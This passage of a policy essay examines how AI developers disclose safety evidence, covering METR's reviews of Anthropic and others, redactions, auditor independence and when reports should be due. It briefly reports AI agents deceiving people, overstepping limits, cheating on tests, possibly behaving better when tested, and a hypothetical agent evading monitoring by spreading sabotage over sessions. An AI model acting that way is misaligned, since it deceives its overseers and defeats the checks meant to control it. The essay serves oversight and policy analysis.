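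Another answer concerned SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models when explicitly told to do it. It told METR privately that the experiments had methodological faults and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed faults.

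The error made the model look more dangerous than it probably was, so Anthropic had no obvious reason to hide it. But a reader of the public version who believed the published figure would have been wrong about the model and too confident in the company's testing.

Four other answers also affected METR's view:

| Subject | What the report claimed | What Anthropic told METR | Effect on METR's view |
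|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals to help with AI safety research | The model refused less often than earlier ones | Some information about the cause | METR dropped a minor issue |
| Cheating | The model's reasoning usually shows no attempt to hide what it is doing | Agents generally reasoned openly about cheating on a set of impossible tasks | METR dropped a minor issue |
| A test of rare, deliberate failures | The test hadn't drawn out the model's full ability, so its results were unreliable | The model's score was low | METR dropped a minor issue |
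| Similarity to Claude Opus 4.5 | The models were similar enough that Opus 4.5's good behaviour was reassuring | Details of the changes in scale and training | METR doubted that Opus 4.5's behaviour gave strong assurance |

The last answer made METR more sceptical, so private answers did not always favour the company. It also led to the only change from Anthropic's confidentiality review, in which METR reworded the issue to reveal less about how the two models' training differed.

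The 4 percent failure and the faults in SHADE-Arena are public only because METR included them in its review. METR did not assess whether Anthropic's own report should have included them, because METR's four tests covered only the five redactions.

#### What the answers did not change

None of the answers changed METR's overall verdict that the risk was very low but not negligible, or settled its two main objections. A careful reader of the public version could have raised both objections. One was that Opus 4.6 might recognise tests and behave better during them. The other was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

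Public evidence also contributed a lot to METR's agreement. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. If a company deployed a model only internally, this evidence would be missing, and private answers would matter more.

The review led Anthropic to improve its report. In February, METR found significant issues with the company's claim that its training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. METR objected that the argument focused on reinforcement learning, although such goals might also arise at other stages of training. After Anthropic revised the report in March, METR rated the analysis behind the claim sufficient. In all, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones.

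Most of these changes made the argument clearer or more complete without adding a safeguard. METR made one recommendation about safeguards, that Anthropic monitor nearly 100 percent of its internal coding sessions instead of 10 percent. Anthropic announced wider monitoring in August, but it had discovered the break-ins by its models in the meantime, so METR's advice may have had little effect on the decision.

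### A survey of sixteen employees

A report can withhold evidence from the public without redacting it. METR's third review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covered a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the danger that AI could automate research and so speed up the development of more dangerous technology. Anthropic had redacted nothing on which it wanted METR's opinion. But according to the review, the section relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring of the pace of research, and a staff survey, and the public could read only summaries of them.

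The main evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The company reported that none believed the model met this threshold. It had already disclosed that five first gave a more worrying answer, and that when it followed up, it found they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model.

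METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had not directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the response as a no. The accurate result was fifteen noes and one missing answer. METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, but removed that criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

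METR had written in its March review of the sabotage report that all five employees changed their answers to negative ones after the follow-up. It had read the unredacted report and asked more than two dozen questions, but still repeated the mistake. It discovered the missing answer only when it revisited the survey and received more detail about the follow-up.

The questionnaire had larger problems. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought there was a 45 percent chance would have given the same answer as one who thought there was almost none. In the introduction, the company also told employees that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have encouraged employees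 to understate what the model could do.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. The other information Anthropic shared privately made a meaningful difference, but METR still needed evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research.

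A duty to justify redactions, like California's, would not have exposed the miscount, because Anthropic had blacked out nothing.

### How far to trust the lesson

In the review of Opus 4.6, METR learned more from the answers to its questions than from the redacted passages. The same was probably true of the pilot, although the passages on effective compute mattered there too. METR said in its May 2026 cross-company report that, except where it noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions about any of the four developers.

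This is a small sample, and most of the detail comes from one reviewer and one company that invited the scrutiny. A developer with something embarrassing in its full text might never send it to a reviewer. METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 were also subject to a veto by the company, so the published ones are those that Anthropic was willing to see published. (METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, which would have made a veto conspicuous.)

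A later redaction may have mattered more. Before publishing its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft omitted or redacted too much. The Next Web reports that the model objected to the redaction of an entire incident, which it considered among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models were aligned. The model suggested that the company could have published a less specific account. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but did not restore the passage.

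A model's review of its own developer's report is weak evidence. This one took 24 minutes, and the model's output flagged its conflict of interest. But if the review was right, the lesson from Opus 4.6 does not extend to reports that hide whole incidents. METR's findings concerned short passages about training and commercial matters. Readers can learn much more about whether to trust a safety case from an incident in which a safeguard failed or a model behaved badly.

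Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have demanded an external review of the August report but had not done so when The Next Web's article appeared. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) urged the trust to ask for one next time. He had only the public version and had to presume that the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

Public readers can still find weaknesses in an argument. In September, MCNAIR (2026), apparently working from public documents, reviewed Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached its threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons. It urged the company to develop new tests with outside experts and to run more evaluations with human participants. It also worked out that the newest automated test for this threshold dated from May, but could say so only to the best of its knowledge. A reader of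 the unredacted version could have asked whether Anthropic had newer, unpublished tests.

According to Webull, Anthropic's updated policy requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports and lets it divide the unredacted review among several reviewers. Dividing the work would bring in specialists. METR, for example, did not look deeply into whether automated AI research was a good early warning for other fields, because it lacked expertise in subjects such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. But a reviewer who sees only one part of a report may not notice that it contradicts another part, and the missing survey answer shows that even a reviewer with wide access can easily overlook something.

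People the company hasn't invited have more trouble getting answers. After Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins, Representative Casar asked whether there had been others, and which models, dates and types of evaluation the company's review of 141,006 test runs had covered. His office lists both questions among those that Anthropic failed to answer fully. Like METR's questions about the scan of training environments, they concern what a search covered as well as what it found.

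The Illinois law will give auditors access to materials, while Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would also let an evaluator question the company's staff. In its reviews, METR found the 4 percent failure, the faulty experiments and the missing survey answer by talking to staff. An auditor who received only the full text of the same reports would probably have missed all three.

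## Who reads the disclosures, and how do readers' incentives shape them?

METR's staff knew what to ask Anthropic because they test AI models themselves. Most other readers of a safety document have less expertise but more power over the developer. Developers write with these readers in mind, since a regulator can fine them, a customer can leave, and a court can order them to hand over their files.

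The external reviewers who see the most depend on the developer for their access, and METR has acknowledged that this dependence affected its judgement. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors became far more honest when the plants they inspected no longer chose and paid them. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in autumn 2026 to let reviewers work inside the company, but each company still chooses its own reviewers.

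### Two descriptions of one monitoring tool

Suppose the developer of the coding agent has to describe its monitoring tool twice, once to a regulator in confidence and once to the public. (The new details are invented.)

| Evidence | Text for the regulator | Text for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Staged attacks | The tool flagged 180 of 200 attacks. It missed 14 of the 16 that the red team spread over several sessions. | The tool catches the great majority of staged attacks. |
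| False alarms | Staff clear about 500 a month. At weekends one person is on duty. | Staff investigate every alert. |
| Incidents | We confirmed three. In one, the agent used a password from a file and the tool did not flag it. | The agent has caused no serious harm. |

Every sentence in the public text is true, but readers wouldn't learn from it that an agent that spreads its sabotage over several sessions evades the tool seven times out of eight. The developer could have disclosed that weakness without explaining how such attacks work.

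Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report had this kind of gap between its public and private versions. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* by the consultant Brinsa (2026). METR read both versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

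### What each reader can do

**Regulators** differ widely in how well they can understand a disclosure. The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Developers hope that candour will earn a regulator's trust but fear that admitting a problem will lead to a fine. If a confidential disclosure shows that a tool misses 14 of 16 attacks of some kind, outsiders won't know if the regulator fails to act. But after an accident the regulator would have to explain why it hadn't acted, so a cautious official might prefer not to ask for the number.

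Legislators can change the rules but need someone to interpret the evidence for them. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed AI systems doing (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

**Boards and employees** can see the most evidence. A board can stop a deployment, but it usually relies on a summary of the evidence from the managers who want to deploy. Safety staff understand the evidence better but have less power. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, the senior staff who recommend safeguards.

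**Customers** mainly want to know whether the agent will damage their own systems. A large customer can demand the detection rate under a confidentiality agreement and buy from a rival if the rate is low. Customers have much less reason to ask about a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

**Investors** may see a selling point where a regulator sees a warning, as with AI that doubles the pace of a company's research. Securities law punishes companies that hide material risks from investors, so lawyers tend to list in a prospectus every danger they can think of. When Anthropic filed its prospectus before its planned IPO, the blogger Mowshowitz noted in *AI #192* that its message to investors differed from its other statements.

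An **insurer** would want the incident log because it has to price the risk of the developer's mistakes, though it would have few past losses to go on. Its interest also ends at the policy limit. If it covers the developer for $100 million and an incident does $1 billion of damage to outsiders, it has no reason to care about the other $900 million.

Competitors are the most expert readers outside the company. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, often talks to researchers who read other companies' system cards and risk reports to learn how they train and monitor models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that public documents are the main way rivals learn about each other's work, because social and legal barriers make it hard to share such details privately. She finds that these documents rarely contain enough practical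 detail to be as useful as they could be. A developer gains nothing directly from a rival copying its monitoring tool and may lose a lot if the rival copies its training methods.

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A rival would not have to stay on good terms with the developer to keep getting work, but it would have a commercial interest in finding faults.

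**Courts** can obtain unredacted documents and answers under oath, which almost no other reader can. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Any company's lawyers will conclude that a thorough incident log can be used as evidence against the company. They may then advise engineers to write less down, or to write "unexpected behaviour" instead of "sabotage".

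**Journalists and the public** have the least access but can cause the most embarrassment. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring, Reuters ran the headline *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The headline was accurate, but OpenAI had let the testers in, and a company that allows no outside testing will not get a headline like it.

### METR's review of four companies

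In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report, probably the broadest external review of AI developers so far. METR examined whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved what non-public information it could disclose.

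METR's *Progress Report* (2026) sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check, but were much worse at stealth and strategy. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring tools caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February and March but could not have made it hard to shut down.

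None of the four companies could veto the public report, though they saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. But a company could withdraw at any time before it approved the use of its information, and METR promised to keep the withdrawal secret, so outsiders cannot know whether a fifth company joined and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing text highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

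In a footnote, METR explained that it relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this had affected the terms and its decisions along the way. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions. A commenter under the post replied that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

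The missing comparisons probably mattered most for safeguards. METR knew that the quality of monitoring varied, but readers couldn't tell which company had the best or worst monitoring tool, so the company with the best one got no public credit. The private reports may have done more good, because each company could learn its own weaknesses from them.

METR and Redwood made a similar admission about their report on the Hugging Face attack. They had not wanted to deter developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and they acknowledged that this had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted it. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. A more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They praised the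 access they eventually got and stood by their findings.

METR can still be blunt, as its published criticisms of Anthropic's February and August reports show.

#### The second round

METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026, and 80,000 Hours expected it to begin within months (*Landmark new METR report*, 2026). METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* mentions a second exercise from August to October, but those dates match a review of Anthropic alone, which METR published on 5 November. METR appears not to have published a second report on all four companies so far.

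The November review covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic supplied METR with internal data over about 11 weeks. METR also interviewed employees, and its full report ran to roughly 100 pages. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

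Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. When METR announced the review, it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than METR considered ideal. The redactions also deprived regulators and anyone else without access of a way to judge METR.

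### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

METR takes no payment for these reviews. It relies on donations, though it accepts access to models and free use of them. Most auditors take a fee from the company they audit, and the best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

Gujarat required its most polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors. In a two-year experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly picked about half of 473 plants and worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for them.

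At the plants in the new system:

- the researchers assigned the auditors at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements;
- engineers returned to some plants, unannounced to the auditor, and measured the same pollutants again;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59 percent actually did. Many auditors reported figures just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the plant was not paying them.

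The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to those of plants under the old system. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose because the regulator could close them. Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because they went to a regulator with that power. A safety case that goes to a weaker authority might become more honest without making the developer change its safeguards.

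The experiment changed four things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. An auditor who knows that someone may repeat the measurements might report honestly even if the plant pays. Random assignment might help less if the auditor hopes to sell the plant something else later. METR's admissions suggest that removing payment is not enough while the developer can decide who gets access.

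Gujarat's old system closely resembled the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, in which the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois law bars fees that depend on the result, but an auditor could still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. AI auditors may have more to lose from a scandal than Gujarat's did, because they will be better known. There are also fewer of them, so a developer would find it harder to replace a respected one without anyone noticing.

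### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Amodei wanted the evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and banning anyone placed at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, before Reuters published its story, Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators, so the story did not cause the change.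 Anthropic denied that the account described all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. A September letter from evaluators, which more than 200 researchers have signed, may have contributed to Anthropic's change. It asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing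 the redacted text. Days later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had held a veto over their review, which they had begun under older terms.

Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers for evaluators, needs the company's approval. Anthropic says this helps it build working relationships with new evaluators. But a new evaluator that hopes to move to a higher tier has a reason to be agreeable while Anthropic can still block its report.

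Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compared its evaluators with the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, but admitted that the comparison was imperfect. The important difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

OpenAI announced its four assessors a month later. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan to place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and whether monitoring would detect the reasoning behind those attempts. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for handling conflicts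 of interest, cooling-off periods and settling disputes.

Critics thought this fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to others and that it expected to deepen the arrangement. Restricting access to employees matters because METR got some of its most useful information about Anthropic by questioning staff. An engineer who knows that the monitoring tool misses attacks spread over several sessions may not want to say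 so if a manager is copied in.

| Review | The company's power over publication | What the reviewer could reveal about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | No veto; could withdraw silently and redact its own information | Redactions that METR thought highly relevant |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | Nothing about specific redactions |
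| METR on Anthropic's research pace, August to October 2026 | Could redact anything non-public | Whether findings depended on redacted text |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Public objections to redactions |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Can ask for confidential information to come out, but not because it is unfavourable | How redactions limit what readers can judge |

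The terms have improved since the summer, at least as written. Neither company's embedded evaluators have had long enough to show whether they will publish something that seriously damages the company. Anthropic's narrow categories may also prove broad in practice. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive subjects, and evidence about the pace of research would often involve both.

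### Ways to make reviewers more independent

Greenblatt, in his post for Redwood Research, proposes reviewers with no financial ties to the developer, who might even sign a contract not to take money from any AI company for five years. Such a contract would stop a reviewer from going easy on a future employer. It would also shrink an already small pool of reviewers, since many people who understand these systems have worked for the companies or might want to. Greenblatt doubts that outsiders are always much better than a company's own safety staff, but he thinks the public can more easily criticise a company for turning away a named outsider than for quietly picking a compliant internal team.

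He would also let several groups with different views read the mostly unredacted version. Groups could apply for a place and qualify by putting down a large deposit, collecting signatures or getting a government to appoint them. A developer would then find it harder to fill every place with sympathetic reviewers. If one reviewer left out an unflattering fact to protect its access, another might include it.

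Each additional reader, however, is another person who could leak information. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and others later probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. Developers can reasonably ask reviewers to prove that they are secure. Banning reviewers from working at two companies at once would have a bigger drawback, because nobody could then compare monitoring tools across the industry from first-hand knowledge.

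Having reviewers comment publicly on redactions is easier, and METR's November review is a good test of this approach. Readers learned that most of the best evidence was missing, what it was broadly about and why Anthropic had withheld it, but they did not get the evidence itself. Greenblatt would also have each company publish its redaction policy in advance, so that reviewers could say whether the company had followed it.

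Cotra worries that outsiders can't tell a good reviewer from a lenient one if both publish only a verdict. She wants reviewers to publish as much of their evidence and methods as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. AVERI, an auditing institute that launched in January 2026 under the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four levels of assurance for audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Readers could at least use such levels to tell whether an auditor spent a week with documents or months with the systems.

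None of these proposals takes the choice of reviewer away from the developer as completely as the Gujarat experiment did. A closer equivalent would be a public body that collected a fee from every frontier developer, kept a list of qualified reviewers and assigned them. The law would have to require developers to give reviewers access, or a developer could refuse its assigned reviewer.

The public body could also repeat some of the tests. Suppose the coding agent's reviewer confirms that the monitoring tool catches 90 percent of attacks, and a second team runs 20 of the same attacks, chosen at random. If the tool catches only 12, someone should ask the reviewer what happened, because a tool that really caught 90 percent would catch 12 or fewer less than once in 2,000 tries. Repeating tests can check detection rates and the share of sessions a tool covers. It would not settle whether 90 percent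 is good enough, or whether the staged attacks resemble what a misaligned agent would do, because neither can be measured directly, whereas the engineers in Gujarat could measure emissions with an instrument in the chimney.

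## Should disclosure be due before a model is released?

Even a fully independent reviewer can't influence a decision the developer has already made. A company's staff have usually been using a model for weeks or months before its release, so a report due at release comes too late to affect that use. It is also due when the company is in the greatest hurry. Regular reports cover internal use better, but a bad release can happen between two of them.

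### Four due dates

Suppose engineers start using the coding agent on 10 February and the company starts selling it on 1 May. The red team knows by early February that the monitoring tool misses most attacks spread over several sessions.

If the report is due before internal deployment, a regulator learns of this weakness by 10 February, when the company can still keep the agent away from critical code. If it is due before external deployment, the regulator may not learn until 1 May. The company could still postpone the sale, but its engineers would have used the agent for 80 days. If the report is due within 30 days of release, it could arrive as late as 31 May. By then customers would also have the agent, and the company could only repair the tool, restrict the agent or withdraw it.

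A quarterly report would arrive on 31 March, a month before the sale, but that timing is partly luck. If the company had started selling on 15 March, the report would have come 16 days too late.

| Due date | What the evidence can still influence | Cost in delay | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before internal deployment | Whether staff use the model, and with what access and safeguards | Holds up the company's own research | No evidence from real use; frequent deadlines, because internal models keep changing |
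| Before external deployment | Whether to release the model, to whom and with what safeguards | Can hold up the launch | Evidence from internal use, but staff may rush |
| Within a set period after release | Repairs, restrictions, withdrawal and the next release | None for the launch | More time to write, and some evidence from customers |
| At regular intervals | Any decision still open on that date, and safeguards for later models | None for a particular launch | Staff can plan the work, but a new model may soon make it out of date |

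Nobody appears to have measured how much delay a disclosure deadline causes. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 give a rough idea of how long the underlying safety work can take. In the summer it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and Help Net Security reports that stricter security brought significant costs and delays to its research. In September it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Most of that time presumably went into fixing safeguards, and describing them to an outsider would have taken much less. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate how much staff time reports on internal models would need, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to inventory those models.

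A check before internal deployment can be quick. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) mentions Anthropic's 24-hour review before it deployed Claude Mythos Preview internally. The review included checks on whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities. An outside reviewer would struggle to do much in a day, though. METR's researcher spent three weeks attacking just part of Anthropic's monitoring.

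### Greenblatt's case against tying reports to releases

Ryan Greenblatt, who prefers risk reports to safety cases, also sees large drawbacks in making disclosure a condition of release. He grants that this timing would be convenient because companies already test their models and publish system cards then. But companies are often in a great rush to release, and any new requirement that blocks a launch pressures staff to finish on time, even if they do the work badly. Safety researchers might also have to drop more useful work to help.

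There is some evidence of this pressure at OpenAI. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the executives added no security measures, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which reprints reporting by The New York Times.

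This episode supports only part of Greenblatt's argument. The schedule reduced the time for testing itself, and some tests have to be done before a release no matter when the report is due. A later deadline for the report would give staff more time to write up those tests but not to run them.

Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk probably comes from internal deployment. A company about to release a model has very likely been using it already, and a thief could already have stolen it. He worries that a rule about releases would lead people to treat everything before a release as safe. Internal use can start long before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, according to Delaney and colleagues. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April.

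Some models never reach the public, so a duty to disclose at public release would not cover them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Anthropic still published a system card, but another developer in the same position might not.

Greenblatt would prefer quarterly reports. His second choice is a report within a set period after release, such as a month. He would also require a company to cover an internal model in its next quarterly report if the model is clearly more capable than anything the company has released and has been in use for longer than a set period. To reduce the burden, lawmakers could apply this rule only above a capability threshold and let companies wait a few months, so that a report wouldn't reveal an upcoming product.

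He does not want reports to be due before internal deployment, at least while AI progresses at roughly its present speed. He thinks that deadline would make the rush even worse, and that companies would resist describing models they hadn't released. The rules would also become complicated as companies trained and deployed models in less distinct steps. He is not certain about any of this, and accepts that a process separate from releases may be too hard to establish.

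### A margin for the next models

A quarterly report may describe a model that is no longer the company's most capable. Greenblatt accepts this because results from one model are evidence about the next, if progress is fairly gradual and the safeguards have some margin. He wants the safeguards to be good enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally six.

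For the coding agent, that would mean staging attacks cleverer than the present agent could manage. If the monitoring tool catches 90 percent of today's attacks but only 60 percent of those the red team expects in six months, the company can't rely on the 90 percent rate for its next model. It would have to improve the tool now or report more often.

This condition is getting harder to meet. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has doubled within a year. If that is right, a margin that once covered six months of progress would now cover three, which is a single reporting period. Greenblatt himself says reports would have to become more frequent if AI greatly sped up AI research.

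On 7 August 2026, midway through a quarter, OpenAI unexpectedly determined that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. At that level, its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to deploy the model. OpenAI disclosed the finding in August. If it had waited for a quarterly report at the end of September, outsiders would have learned of it almost eight weeks after the determination.

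### Would a duty at release keep models inside?

A disclosure duty that applies only at release gives a company one more reason not to release a model. A commenter on Greenblatt's argument feared that this could raise the chance of an "intelligence explosion" hidden from the public, in which AI rapidly improves AI inside a company.

Delaney and colleagues suggest that a developer may not want to release a model that greatly speeds up AI research, because its competitors could use it too. For most models, a disclosure duty would probably give companies little extra reason to hold back, because a report costs far less than the revenue they give up by not selling, though it could matter when a company is undecided.

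No company is known to have kept a model internal to avoid a report. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra after poor results in its own tests.

Regular reports that cover internal models would remove this incentive, since the company would have to report either way. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to a section on internal use inside a system card. Such a section could be limited to how internal models helped to build the released one, and might leave out a model used only for unrelated research.

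### The case for a check before release

If the developer bears the burden of proof, as Buhl and colleagues want, it makes sense to ask for the safety case before the release decision. A convincing safety case disclosed a month after release may reassure people, but if the case is unconvincing, people have already been exposed to the risk for a month.

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a safety case is incomplete and cannot support a deployment decision if it leaves known objections unanswered and gives no argument for accepting the remaining risk. Outsiders can apply that test in time only if they read the case before deployment.

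An early check is most valuable when a company can't undo its decision. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a system that can stop its research models' output within 35 seconds. A company that sells access to a model can also withdraw that access, though this may disrupt its customers' work. But if it publishes the model's weights, people will keep their copies whatever a later report finds. Greenblatt's quarterly schedule therefore suits research models and models sold through access much better than models with published weights.

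Two releases in 2025 show that a promise to disclose achieves little without a firm deadline. Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports on all significant new models it released to the public, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* mentions the argument that Google's promise didn't specifically require a report at release. But for weeks, the public could not tell whether Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro at all, or whether the model had dangerous capabilities.

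A duty to report before release would have applied to both Google's model and GPT-4.1. Greenblatt's second choice, a report within a month of release, might have allowed much of Google's delay. The quarterly reports he proposes would have covered GPT-4.1 if they had to include every model in use. California's SB 53 now requires a report by the time of release, although a developer in a hurry could probably comply with one that gives little detail. It is unknown whether the extra weeks improved Google's report.

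A deadline at release can also discourage a developer from looking for faults shortly before it. Suppose that the coding agent's monitoring tool has a 5 percent chance each year of finding a fault in the last weeks before a launch. Repairs would take two weeks, and each week of delay would cost $10 million. If the company has to report before release, it must either pay for the delay or launch with a fault that everyone can read about. The delay adds an expected $1 million a year to the cost of having the tool. In the earlier example with an attentive public, the tool was worth deploying by only $0.5 million, so the company would now do without it. (These figures are invented too.)

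The company could avoid most of this cost by testing earlier, as a regulator would want. Under a quarterly schedule, it could launch first and repair the fault later. That would make finding the fault less costly for the company but leave customers exposed until the repair.

### OpenAI's proposal to check before training continues

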